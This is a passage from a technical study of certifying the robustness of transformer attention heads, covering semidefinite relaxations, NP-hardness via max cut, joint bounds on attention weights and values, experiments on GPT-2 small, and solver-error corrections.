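### The moment matrix

Stack the perturbations into one vector $\xi = (u, u')$ and let a symmetric matrix $Y$ hold a lifted variable for every product of two entries of $\xi$. The bilinear term becomes a sum of lifted variables with the entries of $Q$ as coefficients, so the whole score is linear in $\xi$ and $Y$. The condition $|u|^2 \le \rho^2$ becomes linear too, because $|u|^2$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $Y$ that belong to $u$. What remains is to tie $Y$ to $\xi$. The moment matrix does this:

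$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \\ \xi & Y \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $Y = \xi\xi^\top$, then $X$ is the vector $(1,\xi)$ times its own transpose, so it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in the top-left corner comes from some $\xi$ in this way. The rank condition isn't convex, since the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. The relaxation, named after Naum Shor, drops the rank condition and keeps only positive semidefiniteness.

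Every positive semidefinite $X$ with a 1 in the corner contains the means of the entries of some random vector $\xi$ and the means of their pairwise products. The relaxation therefore maximizes the average score over random inputs that satisfy the constraints on average. This is weaker than requiring every input to satisfy them, since individual draws can leave the ball as long as the mean of $|u|^2$ is at most $\rho^2$.

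The S-procedure is the dual of the semidefinite relaxation. If we can prove with some choice of multipliers that the score is at most $b$, the remainder in that proof is a quadratic that is never negative. Its average over any random input is also nonnegative, so no moment matrix that meets the constraints gives a score above $b$. For balls and boxes of positive size, the best multipliers give a bound equal to the relaxation's value.

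### Multiplying bounds together

Let the tokens be single numbers with $M = 1$, and let the query token lie in $[-2,0]$ and the key token in $[0,2]$. Their product is never positive. In terms of perturbations between $-1$ and $1$, the score is

$$s = (-1+u)(1+u') = -1 + u - u' + uu' .$$

With only the constraints $u^2 \le 1$ and $u'^2 \le 1$, the relaxation gives an upper bound of $\tfrac12$. The S-procedure proof is

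$$\tfrac12 - s = \tfrac12(1-u^2) + \tfrac12(1-u'^2) + \tfrac12(u-u'-1)^2 ,$$

and no smaller bound is possible with these constraints. A random input that is $(1.37, 0.37)$ half the time and $(-0.37, -1.37)$ otherwise has a score of $\tfrac12$ in both cases. Both points lie outside the box, but the mean of $u^2$ and the mean of $u'^2$ are exactly 1.

Multiplying two known bounds gives a constraint that excludes this input. On the box, $1-u$ and $1+u'$ are both nonnegative, so their product is too. Expanding the product and writing $w$ for the lifted $uu'$ gives $w \le 1 - u + u'$, which is one of the McCormick inequalities. It is linear in the variables of the relaxation, so it can be added to the other constraints. It implies $s \le 0$, and 0 is the true maximum.

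Multiplying the two bounds on a single variable also gives a constraint. If $l \le x \le h$, then $(x-l)(h-x) \ge 0$, which limits the lifted square of $x$ to at most $(l+h)x - lh$. Raghunathan and colleagues used this constraint on the inputs of ReLU networks and explained geometrically why a smaller lifted square tightens the bound. In the probabilistic picture, the constraint limits the variance of $x$ to at most $(m-l)(h-m)$, where $m$ is the mean, so a random input has little variance if its mean is close to either end of the interval.

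For a single product, the McCormick inequalities are tighter than positive semidefiniteness, since they already describe the convex hull. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same for a single ReLU, where a linear relaxation beats the semidefinite one. The advantage reverses when several units share inputs. Take the two-dimensional tokens of the earlier example, with score

$$t_1r_1 + t_2r_1 + t_1r_2 - t_2r_2$$

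and all four numbers in $[-1,1]$. Separate McCormick bounds add up to 4, the semidefinite bound is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, and the true maximum is 2. Adding the McCormick inequalities to the semidefinite program doesn't help here. When all means are zero, they require only that each lifted product lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the moment matrix implies that anyway. The inequality for the loop of four products does close the gap.

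The moment matrix also rules out the negative squares that the McCormick inequalities allowed when a token attends to itself. A diagonal entry of $Y$ represents $z^2$, and a positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entries.

Two tokens with 64 coordinates each have 4,096 products between them and 16,384 McCormick inequalities, so adding them all takes a lot of computation. Ataei tried such products in relaxations of small synthetic heads with tokens in boxes. They did not change the rate at which the gap shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller.

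### When the bound is exact

The score of a token with itself is a quadratic function of one perturbation. If that perturbation lies in a ball, the semidefinite relaxation gives the exact maximum by the S-lemma, even when the function has linear terms.

For two different tokens there are two balls, and the S-lemma no longer covers the problem. The relaxation is still exact if the linear terms vanish. Let $|u| \le \rho$ and $|u'| \le \rho'$, and let $\|Q\|$ be the largest singular value of $Q$. The maximum of $u^\top Qu'$ is $\rho\rho'\|Q\|$, which the corresponding singular vectors attain. The multipliers $\|Q\|\rho'/(2\rho)$ and $\|Q\|\rho/(2\rho')$ on the two ball constraints prove the matching upper bound, because they leave the remainder

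$$\frac{\|Q\|}{2}\left(\frac{\rho'}{\rho}|u|^2 + \frac{\rho}{\rho'}|u'|^2\right) - u^\top Qu' \;\ge\; \|Q\|\,|u|\,|u'| - u^\top Qu' \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Ataei proves the same result from the moment matrix. The block of $Y$ that holds the products between $u$ and $u'$ has a nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) of at most $\rho\rho'$, and the lifted bilinear term is at most $\|Q\|$ times that norm.

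The bound can be exact even when the solver returns a matrix of rank greater than one. Changing the sign of both perturbations in an optimal pair leaves $u^\top Qu'$ unchanged, so the average of the two pairs' moment matrices is also optimal. This average has rank two and its means are zero, so one can't read a worst-case input from them, but an interval on the score requires only the optimal value.

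### Boxes and the Grothendieck constant

If $u$ and $u'$ range over boxes centered at zero, we can rescale every coordinate to lie between $-1$ and $1$. The bilinear term then reaches its maximum at a corner, where every coordinate is $1$ or $-1$. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors, so the relaxation lets each coordinate become a vector of length at most one, pointing in any direction. The rank-one condition, which the relaxation drops, would force all of these vectors onto one line. Zhang explains this for ReLU networks in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*.

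In the two-dimensional example, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are at right angles, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ point along $t_1 + t_2$ and $t_1 - t_2$. Three of the four dot products are $0.71$ and the last is $-0.71$. Since the score subtracts the last one, the total is $2.83$, which is $1.41$ times the largest total possible with signs.

Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that, for matrices of every size, the maximum over unit vectors is at most a fixed multiple of the maximum over signs. The smallest such multiple is the Grothendieck constant $K_G$. The semidefinite bound on the bilinear term over centered boxes is therefore at most $K_G$ times the true maximum.

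Ataei uses a bound from the 1970s by Jean-Louis Krivine, $K_G < 1.783$. Krivine conjectured that $K_G$ equals the exact form of this bound, about $1.7822$, but *The Grothendieck constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound* (2011) disproved this. The known range for $K_G$ narrowed quickly in 2026. The lower limit had been about $1.677$ since 1984, and *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) raised it by $10^{-26}$. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), working with an AI research system, then raised it to $6\pi/11 \approx 1.714$ in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026) proved $1.773 \le K_G \le 1.7799$ in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, and Peng (2026) proved a slightly lower upper limit, $1.77987164$, in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*.

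The semidefinite bound is therefore at most 78% too high, and for some matrices it is about 77% too high. An efficient method with a better guarantee may not exist. The Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate, implies that approximating the maximum over signs within any factor below $K_G$ is NP-hard.

### Linear terms and a trained model

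In practice the original tokens are not zero, so the linear terms are present and the relaxation can be loose for balls as well. Ataei compared the semidefinite bound with the exact maximum score on synthetic instances with such off-center tokens. The ratio of the bound to the maximum reached $1.40$ for balls and $1.23$ for boxes, but these are the worst ratios in a sample, not upper limits. In the one-dimensional example, without the constant $-1$, the bound is $1.5$ and the maximum is $1$.

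Small perturbations of long tokens are a more favorable case. With $B_i$ and $B_j$ equal to the identity and both perturbations of length at most $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|s - \bar z_i^\top M\bar z_j| \;\le\; \|M\|\,\big(\rho|\bar z_j| + \rho|\bar z_i| + \rho^2\big).$$

If both tokens have the same length and $\rho$ is 1% of it, the two linear terms in this bound sum to 200 times the bilinear term. Ataei reports that the linear terms also dominated in the experiments on GPT-2 small, where perturbations ranged from 0.1% to 5% of a token's length. The relaxation can lose accuracy only through the bilinear term, because lifting leaves the linear terms unchanged.

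On GPT-2, the semidefinite score intervals were narrower than the Cauchy–Schwarz intervals by a median factor of 3.3. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound replaces the length of $M\bar z_j$ with $\|M\|\,|\bar z_j|$, and the two are equal only if the token points in the direction that $M$ stretches most. The semidefinite program uses the actual vectors $p$ and $r$.

The semidefinite program is small enough to solve for every key. Each token in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, but the score depends on the two tokens only through a 64-dimensional query and a 64-dimensional key. The moment matrix therefore needs 129 rows instead of 1,537, and each solve takes a fraction of a second. Ataei widens the intervals by a relative $10^{-7}$ to allow for numerical error. This margin is larger than the solver's tolerance, but it doesn't make the bounds rigorous, as interval arithmetic would.

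### Why no efficient method is always accurate

Ataei proves that the worst case over boxes is NP-hard to compute, even with two tokens, by constructing a head whose worst case encodes the maximum cut of a graph. The maximum cut is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the vertices are divided between them.

The encoding uses a matrix introduced by Noga Alon and Assaf Naor. The vector $u'$ has one entry per vertex, and the sign of each entry gives that vertex's group. For each edge between vertices $a$ and $b$, the matrix $Q$ has two rows, one with $1$ at $a$ and $-1$ at $b$, and the other with the signs swapped. Each row has its own entry in $u$, and with the best choice of $u$ it contributes $|u'_a - u'_b|$ to $u^\top Qu'$. This contribution is 2 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. Since each edge has two rows, the maximum of $u^\top Qu'$ is four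 times the maximum cut.

The head has a query token that contains $u$ and another token that contains $u'$. Its weights give the other token a score of $s = u^\top Qu'/T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Q$, and give the query token a score of 0. The values are fixed at 1 for the other token and 0 for the query token, so the output is the attention weight on the other token, $e^s/(1+e^s)$, which increases with $s$. Since $T$ is four times the number of edges, the largest possible $s$ is the largest fraction of edges that can run between two groups. For a triangle this fraction is $\tfrac23$, and the worst-case output is about $0.66$. An efficient method for computing this worst case for all graphs would also solve the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

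Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an upper bound that exceeds the maximum output by at most $1/200$ of the output's range. To prove this, Ataei divides $u^\top Qu'$ by the semidefinite estimate of its maximum instead of by $T$. By Grothendieck's inequality, and allowing for numerical error, that estimate is at most $1.785$ times the true maximum, so the score ranges over an interval of length between $1.12$ and 2. The output's range is below $0.463$, so an algorithm with this guarantee would have an error below $0.003$. Inverting the function $e^s/(1+e^s)$ would then give the largest score to within $0.021$, and the maximum of $u^\top Qu'$ to within a factor of $1.038$. Johan Håstad proved that no efficient algorithm approximates the maximum cut to within a factor smaller than $17/16 = 1.0625$, unless P = NP.

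The constant $1/200$ comes from estimates chosen for convenience, and Ataei did not try to improve it. Both theorems are about the hardest heads of a given kind, with weights built from a graph. Trained heads may be much easier, but a method that is efficient and accurate on them must exploit a property that the constructed heads lack.

Finding the worst-case attention output is hard because the scores depend jointly on tokens that range over boxes, not because of the softmax. If the values were fixed and each score could move independently in its own interval, it would only require ranking the tokens by value, setting the scores of the first few to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, and comparing the possible cutoffs.

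Neither proof extends to balls, because balls have no corners to represent the two groups. For the same two-token construction with $u$ and $u'$ in centered balls, the largest score is $\rho\rho'\|Q\|/T$, which directly gives the worst-case output. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary.

### The exact worst case when the query is fixed

If nothing perturbs the token at the query's position, the bilinear term disappears and each score depends on one key token only. Let $h_j$ be the component of the value $v_j$ that the certificate measures. The measured output is

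$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The denominator is positive, so $\varphi \ge \lambda$ holds exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0$. Each term of this sum contains one token, and the tokens vary independently, so the largest possible sum is

$$H(\lambda) = \sum_j \max_{z_j}\, e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) .$$

Some input reaches an output of $\lambda$ or more if and only if $H(\lambda) \ge 0$. Every term decreases as $\lambda$ grows, so $H$ has a single root, which is the worst case $p^\star$. Bisection finds it to any accuracy. The tokens that attain the maxima at the root form a worst-case input, so the algorithm gives both a certificate and a matching attack.

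Consider a head with one fixed token, whose score and value are both 0, and one token that depends on a number $u$ in $[-1,1]$, with score $u$ and value $1-u$. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $e^u(1-u-\lambda)$ reaches its maximum, $e^{-\lambda}$, at $u = -\lambda$. Hence $H(\lambda) = e^{-\lambda} - \lambda$, and its root is about $0.567$. Multiplying the largest value, 2, by the largest attention weight, $0.73$, would give a bound of $1.46$, but these occur at opposite ends of the interval.

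Even when a token has many coordinates, only the pair $(s_j, h_j)$ matters, and both numbers are linear in the token. If the token ranges over a box with $r$ coordinates, the pairs fill a polygon with at most $2r$ corners, and the maximum is at a corner or at a point on an edge given by a formula. If the token ranges over an ellipsoid, the pairs fill an ellipse, and the maximum is at one of at most five boundary points, found by solving a polynomial equation of degree at most four. For a fixed number of corners per polygon, each evaluation of $H$ therefore takes time proportional to the number of keys.

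Ataei applied the algorithm to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with four query positions, five prompts and six perturbation sizes. The median time to compute each of the 17,280 worst cases was 0.13 seconds. For 2,880 cases at one query position, Ataei also ran a local search from many starting points, and it found the exact worst case every time, up to a negligible error. So with a fixed query, the gap between a certificate and the best known attack on these heads came entirely from the looseness of the certificate.

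The same idea works when the query varies over a finite list, as when each token may be replaced only by words from its own list of synonyms. One solves the fixed-query problem for each candidate at the query's position and takes the largest result. With 20 tokens and ten candidates each, there are $10^{20}$ possible inputs but only ten fixed-query problems.

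## Bounding a whole attention head: scores, weights and values together

A head multiplies each attention weight $a_j$ by a value that also varies, so a bound on the scores alone does not bound its output. Let $h_j$ again be the component of the value $v_j$ that the certificate measures, so the measured output is $\varphi = \sum_j a_jh_j$. Huang and colleagues bound each product $a_jh_j$ separately over a box, as they do the products inside a score.

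A more direct approach converts score intervals into weight intervals. A weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all others are at their lower limits, so

$$a_j^{\text{hi}} = \Big(1 + \sum_{l\ne j} e^{\,s_l^{\text{lo}} - s_j^{\text{hi}}}\Big)^{-1},$$

and swapping the limits gives $a_j^{\text{lo}}$. Ataei then sets every value to its maximum $h_j^{\max}$ and picks the weights in these intervals that make $\sum_j a_jh_j^{\max}$ largest. The weights must sum to one and stay close to the softmax of the interval midpoints. Sorting the keys by value solves this problem exactly, in 1.4 seconds for a million keys. The result is a valid certificate, called the separate bound below.

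### What separate bounds lose

Ataei shows the weakness with two keys and a fixed query. One key is fixed, with score 0 and (after adding a constant to both values) value 0. The other depends on a number $t$ between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, with score $t/2$ and value $1-2t$. Raising $t$ therefore raises the key's weight and lowers its value. The output is

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{1-2t}{1+e^{-t/2}} .$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, the output is largest at $t = -0.1$, where the value is $1.2$ and the weight is $0.4875$, so the output is $0.585$. The separate bound multiplies the value $1.2$ by the largest weight, $0.5125$, and gives $0.615$. That weight occurs only at $t = 0.1$, where the value is $0.8$, so no input produces both the largest value and the largest weight.

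The gap in this example is $(1+2\rho)\tanh(\rho/4)$, which is close to $\rho/4$ for small $\rho$. The output moves over a range of about $1.75\rho$. The gap is 17% of that range at $\rho = 0.1$ and 15% at $\rho = 0.01$. It never falls below one seventh of the range, so a smaller perturbation shrinks the bound but does not make it tight relative to the range.

In general, the gap of the separate bound is at most $\Delta R$, where the score width $\Delta$ is the length of the longest interval in which any one score can move, and $R$ is half the difference between the largest and smallest possible values. This limit does not depend on the number of keys. In the example, $\Delta R$ is $0.06$, twice the actual gap. The separate bound becomes accurate when one of the $n$ keys dominates. If that key's score always exceeds the others by at least $\gamma$, the gap is also at most $4(n-1)e^{-\gamma}R$.

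No method that uses only these intervals can prove a bound below $0.615$. Suppose the score and value of the moving key depended on two independent numbers, each between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. The intervals would be the same, but some input would combine the largest weight with the largest value, so the worst case would be $0.615$. A method that uses only the intervals returns the same bound for both heads, and that bound must be at least $0.615$ to be valid for the second.

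Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, reached a similar conclusion by analyzing the softmax. They compute the exact worst case over independent score intervals when the values are fixed, and prove that no bound based on those intervals alone can be tighter. They conclude that tighter bounds need information about how scores vary with each other or with the values. On small test cases with one row of attention, their average remaining gap was $0.205$, of which $0.157$ came from bounding the values separately.

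### One matrix for perturbations and weights

The joint relaxation lifts the second product as well as the first. Ataei collects the perturbations $u_j$ of all tokens and all the attention weights in one vector,

$$\xi = (u_1, \dots, u_n, a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

and forms its moment matrix. Write $Y[a_j,u_j]$ for the block that stands for the weight of key $j$ times the perturbation of its token. The value is linear in the token, $h_j = h_j^0 + g_j\cdot u_j$, so the measured output becomes linear in the matrix:

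$$\Phi = \sum_j \big(h_j^0\,\bar a_j + g_j\cdot Y[a_j,u_j]\big).$$

If we treat the inputs as random, $\bar a_j$ and $\bar u_j$ are means and $\Phi$ is the average output. The program maximizes $\Phi$ over positive semidefinite matrices that satisfy the following constraints, written for tokens in balls of radius $\rho_j$.

**Tokens.** As in the single-score case, $|\bar u_j| \le \rho_j$, and the diagonal entries of $Y$ that belong to $u_j$ sum to at most $\rho_j^2$.

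**Scores.** Each score is linear in $\xi$ and $Y$. It must stay in its certified interval, which the smaller two-token relaxation computes beforehand.

Taking logarithms turns the softmax into a subtraction, $\log a_j = s_j - \tau$ with $\tau = \log\sum_l e^{s_l}$. The program adds an unknown for $\tau$, confined to an interval, and defines $t_j = s_j - \tau$, so that $a_j = e^{t_j}$. The region above this exponential curve is convex, so the program can require $\bar a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ without any loss. The region below it isn't convex, so the program requires $\bar a_j$ to lie on or below the secant, the straight line through the curve's endpoints on the known interval for $t_j$. The program also requires the weights to sum to one.

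On an interval of length $w_j$, the secant lies at most $a_j^{\text{hi}}w_j^2/8$ above the curve, so the two are close when the interval is short. For a weight between $0.4$ and $0.6$ the largest gap is about $0.010$, and for one between $0.49$ and $0.51$ it is about $0.0001$. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, had already used the exact exponential as the lower bound and a secant as the upper bound. They bounded the softmax on its own, so the multiplication by the values has to be handled in a later step.

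**Weights.** Each weight lies in its interval, so $(a_j - a_j^{\text{lo}})(a_j^{\text{hi}} - a_j) \ge 0$. Equivalently, the weight is never further from the interval's midpoint $m_j$ than half the interval's length. Squaring both distances and replacing $a_j^2$ with its lifted variable gives

$$Y[a_j,a_j] - 2m_j\,\bar a_j + m_j^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14\big(a_j^{\text{hi}} - a_j^{\text{lo}}\big)^2 .$$

Raghunathan and colleagues placed this constraint on the inputs of ReLU networks. The left side is the weight's mean squared distance from $m_j$, which is at least the weight's variance, so the right side is also an upper bound on the variance.

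**Products with the token sets.** Since $a_j$ is between 0 and 1 and $|u_j| \le \rho_j$, the vector $a_ju_j$ has length at most $\rho_ja_j$, and $(1-a_j)u_j$ has length at most $\rho_j(1-a_j)$. Both bounds also hold for the corresponding lifted variables. Multiplying $\sum_j a_j = 1$ by a perturbation $u_k$ gives another linear constraint, $\sum_j Y[a_j,u_k] = \bar u_k$.

With these products, the joint relaxation is never worse than the separate bound. The limit $|Y[a_j,u_j]| \le \rho_j\bar a_j$ implies

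$$\Phi \;\le\; \sum_j \bar a_j\,(h_j^0 + \rho_j|g_j|) = \sum_j \bar a_j\,h_j^{\max},$$

and the mean weights satisfy the conditions that the separate bound imposes. The relaxation is also valid, because every admissible input, together with the weights it produces, gives a matrix that meets all the constraints and has $\Phi = \varphi$. For the two-key example it returns the true worst case to within solver precision. The worst input there puts the score at the end of its interval, where the secant meets the curve.

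### Why the gap is quadratic in the radius

Let $r$ be the value of the joint relaxation and $p^\star$ the true worst case. Ataei proves that

$$0 \;\le\; r - p^\star \;\le\; K \;+\; \eta R \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_j (a_j^{\text{hi}} - a_j^{\text{lo}})\,\nu_j .$$

The term $K$ measures the slack in the secants, $\eta$ the slack in the scores, and the sum the slack in the products of weights and values. The proof starts from any matrix that satisfies the constraints. Its mean perturbations $\bar u_j$ lie in the balls, so they form an admissible input. The true output at that input is therefore at most $p^\star$. The rest of the proof bounds how far $\Phi$ can exceed this output.

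The average of a product differs from the product of the averages by a covariance, so

$$\Phi = \sum_j \bar a_j\,h_j(\bar u_j) + \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(a_j, h_j).$$

A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The weight constraint limits the standard deviation of the weight on key $j$ to $\tfrac12(a_j^{\text{hi}} - a_j^{\text{lo}})$. The standard deviation of the key's value is at most $\nu_j = \rho_j|g_j|$, the furthest that value can move. This gives the sum in the error bound.

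The average score also differs from the score of the average input, by a covariance between the query and key perturbations. This difference is at most $\|Q_j\|\rho_i\rho_j$, where $Q_j$ is the matrix of the bilinear term and $i$ is the query's position. We write $\eta$ for the largest of these bounds over the keys. If no score changes by more than $\eta$, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most $\eta$, so the output moves by at most $\eta R$. This term is zero when the query is fixed.

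What is left is the secant. Let $d_j = \bar a_j - e^{t_j}$ be the excess weight that the secant lets through, $\sigma_j$ the true softmax weights for the same scores, and $\bar h = \sum_j\sigma_jh_j$ the output they give. The numbers $e^{t_j}$ are proportional to $\sigma_j$ and sum to $1 - \sum_l d_l$. Hence $\bar a_j = (1-\sum_l d_l)\,\sigma_j + d_j$, and

$$\sum_j (\bar a_j - \sigma_j)\,h_j = \sum_j d_j\,(h_j - \bar h).$$

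Excess weight on a key raises the bound only if the key's value is above the average. $K$ is the largest value of $\sum_j d_j\chi_j$ when no $d_j$ exceeds the largest distance between the secant and the curve and the $d_j$ sum to at most $1 - \sum_j a_j^{\text{lo}}$. Here $\chi_j$ is a precomputed limit on how far the value of key $j$ can exceed the output, and it is zero if that value cannot exceed the output.

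The weighting by value matters in practice. Over 6,442 cases from GPT-2 small, Ataei found a rank correlation of $0.93$ between the measured gap and $K$, but only $0.76$ between the gap and the secant slack without the values. Heads with concentrated attention often have most of their slack on keys with little weight and low values, where it adds little to the gap.

Each part of the error bound shrinks like $\rho^2$ as the radius $\rho$ decreases. The weight intervals and the value movements $\nu_j$ each shrink in proportion to $\rho$, so their products shrink like $\rho^2$. The term $\eta$ contains $\rho_i\rho_j$, and the distance from secant to curve depends on the square of an interval length proportional to $\rho$. Since the output moves in proportion to $\rho$, the error becomes negligible relative to that movement as the perturbation gets smaller. The radius at which the bound is accurate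 to within $\varepsilon$ scales like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the separate bound in the two-key example.

The argument depends on the weight constraint. A simpler constraint, $Y[a_j,a_j] \le \bar a_j$, is also valid because $a_j^2 \le a_j$, but it allows a weight with mean $\tfrac12$ to have a standard deviation of $\tfrac12$ however small the perturbation is. The covariance with the value can then be as large as $\tfrac12\nu_j$, which shrinks only linearly in $\rho$.

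Ataei tested the effect on small synthetic heads with eight-dimensional tokens and two to four keys, using a global solver to find the worst cases. The table gives the median slope of log gap against log radius for tokens in balls of radius up to 0.1. A slope of 2 means that halving the radius divides the gap by four.

| Bound | Random heads | Two keys tied in score | One dominant key | Rank-one query-key matrix |
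|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Joint, simpler weight constraint | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| Joint | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

So a change to one inequality per key removes most of the benefit of solving the semidefinite program at small radii.

The $\rho^2$ rate is the best that can be proved for this relaxation. Suppose the moving key of the two-key example ranges over a disc of radius $\rho$, with score $u_1/2$ and value $1-2u_2$. The worst score then lies inside its interval, where the secant is strictly above the curve. As $\rho$ shrinks, the gap of the joint relaxation stays above about $\rho^2/130$, and numerical solutions gave gaps between $0.0080\rho^2$ and $0.0122\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the joint relaxation has a gap of about $0.0001$, while the separate bound has a gap of about $0.014$.

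### A check against exact worst cases in GPT-2 small

When the query is fixed, bisection finds a head's exact worst case, so one can measure a certificate's gap directly. Ataei did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five plain English sentences of 19 to 22 tokens, which gave 720 cases for each radius tested. The query was the fifth token, which attends to itself and the four tokens before it. Each of those four tokens' vectors could move within a ball around its actual value, with a radius between 0.2% and 2% of the vector's length. The certificate bounded the head's output along its unperturbed direction. Gaps in the table are percentages of the exact range over which the output can move.

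| Radius | Joint: median gap | Joint: middle half of cases | Joint: largest gap | Joint: cases within 1% | Separate: median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.39% | 0.12–0.70% | 2.0% | 89% | 17.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.3–1.8% | 5.6% | 50% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.8–3.9% | 13% | 32% | 19.3% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 1.8–8.4% | 28% | 15% | 21.5% |

For the separate bound, the relative gap hardly depends on the radius, as in the two-key example. For the joint relaxation, it falls roughly in proportion to the radius, as expected when a quadratic gap is divided by a linear range. Between the two smallest radii, the absolute gap of the joint relaxation had a median slope of 2.04, with half of all cases between 2.01 and 2.07, compared with a slope of 1.04 for the separate bound. Across all four radii, the joint relaxation's slope was 2.11, so the rate held well beyond the smallest perturbations. The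 theoretical error bound was fairly close, with the measured gap reaching up to 78% of it.

These results are for one head at a time. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so adding their certificates gives a valid bound for the layer, but it may be loose because the worst input for one head need not be the worst for another. The next layer applies another normalization and another set of products to the sum, which the relaxation does not cover. The analysis perturbs each token independently, after layer normalization. A change to the text or to an earlier layer moves the tokens together and passes through the normalization first, so bounding its effects by a ball around each token would need a separate argument. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has only 12 layers, and Ataei reports no results for a larger model.

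### Solver time and solver error

The matrix contains every perturbed token at once, so it grows with the context. As with the score intervals, Ataei shrinks the matrix without changing the bound, this time by replacing each token's 768 coordinates with the 192 of its query, key and value. With a varying query, the median solve still took 22 seconds for 5 keys, 115 for 9 and 382 for 13, on four processor threads. With a fixed query and 5 keys, it took about 10 seconds. The times for a varying query grow roughly with the cube of the number of keys. If that continued, a head with 100 keys would need about two days. Even with 13 keys, one solve for each of the 144 heads takes about 15 hours.

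A smaller relaxation might avoid this growth. The proof of the error bound uses only the parts of the matrix that belong to the query, one key and that key's weight. Requiring only these parts to be positive semidefinite, rather than the whole matrix, preserves the bound and makes the program grow linearly with the number of keys. Ataei did not measure how much accuracy this would lose. The same problem arises when certifying ReLU networks. *(DNN)^2 (2026)* studies a semidefinite relaxation that is tighter than the standard one but too large for interior-point solvers at practical scale, and replaces its matrix with a product of smaller factors.

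Numerical error can also invalidate the bound, because a solver returns only an approximate optimum, which may be slightly too low to be an upper bound. A preliminary run solved 60,154 semidefinite programs for synthetic heads. In 230 of them, the solver's answer was below a value already known to be attainable, by up to $0.00066$.

The S-procedure provides a remedy, since any nonnegative multipliers prove some bound, even if they are not optimal. Suppose that the solver's multipliers prove

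$$\Phi \;\le\; b + \langle F, X\rangle$$

for every matrix $X$ that meets the constraints, where $\langle F,X\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. With perfect multipliers, $F$ has no positive eigenvalue, the last term cannot be positive, and $b$ is a valid bound. With approximate ones, $F$ may have a small positive eigenvalue. If the largest is $\delta$, then $\langle F,X\rangle$ is at most $\delta$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $X$. The constraints limit that sum to $T = 1 + \sum_j\rho_j^2 + \sum_j(a_j^{\text{hi}})^2$, so $b + \delta T$ is valid whatever the solver did. Ataei uses a rescaled version of this correction, which also covers errors in the variables outside the matrix.

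*Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices (2007)* derives bounds of this type for general semidefinite programs. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming (2020)* uses an eigenvalue correction to get valid certificates for neural networks from any nonnegative multipliers.

On GPT-2 small, the correction raised the bound by a median of only $2\times10^{-7}$. Because the result no longer depended on a very accurate solver to be valid, the tolerances could be loosened, which made the solves five times faster. The remaining weakness is rounding error in computing the correction. Ataei adds a generous allowance for this error, but a fully rigorous certificate would need a bound on the eigenvalue proven with interval arithmetic.

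## Constraints for SwiGLU and other gated units

The softmax keeps the attention weight $a_j$ in the product $a_jh_j$ between 0 and 1, but neither factor has such a bound in a SwiGLU layer. Each hidden coordinate there computes $w = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are linear functions of the token. If we know that $|g| \le G$ and $|u| \le U$, for instance from normalization or from a clamp that some released models put on the gate, a proof can either constrain the activation and the multiplication separately or bound $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ as one function of two variables.

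### A slope constraint and a local product constraint

Write $p = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, so that $w = pu$. The steepest slope of SiLU is about $1.10$, according to the table of activation functions by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The lowest slope follows from the identity $\mathrm{SiLU}(t) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-t) = t$. Differentiating it shows that the slopes at $t$ and $-t$ add up to 1, so the lowest slope is about $-0.10$. Any two inputs therefore satisfy

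$$(\Delta p + 0.1\,\Delta g)(\Delta p - 1.1\,\Delta g) \le 0 ,$$

and this needs no bounding set.

The product does need one. On $|g| \le G$, the gate $p$ runs from a minimum $p_{\min}$ up to $P = \mathrm{SiLU}(G)$. The minimum is about $-0.28$, which SiLU reaches at $g \approx -1.28$, or $\mathrm{SiLU}(-G)$ if $G$ is smaller than that. A proof that compares the unit's output with zero can use

$$p(g-p) \ge 0, \qquad U^2p^2 - w^2 \ge 0, \qquad (Pu - w)(w - p_{\min}u) \ge 0 .$$

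The first is the sector bound of SiLU and holds everywhere. The second requires $|u| \le U$, and the third, a sector bound with respect to $u$, requires only $|g| \le G$. The S-procedure combines the first two through the identity

$$U^2g^2 - w^2 = (U^2p^2 - w^2) + 2U^2\,p(g-p) + U^2(g-p)^2 ,$$

which proves $|w| \le U|g|$.

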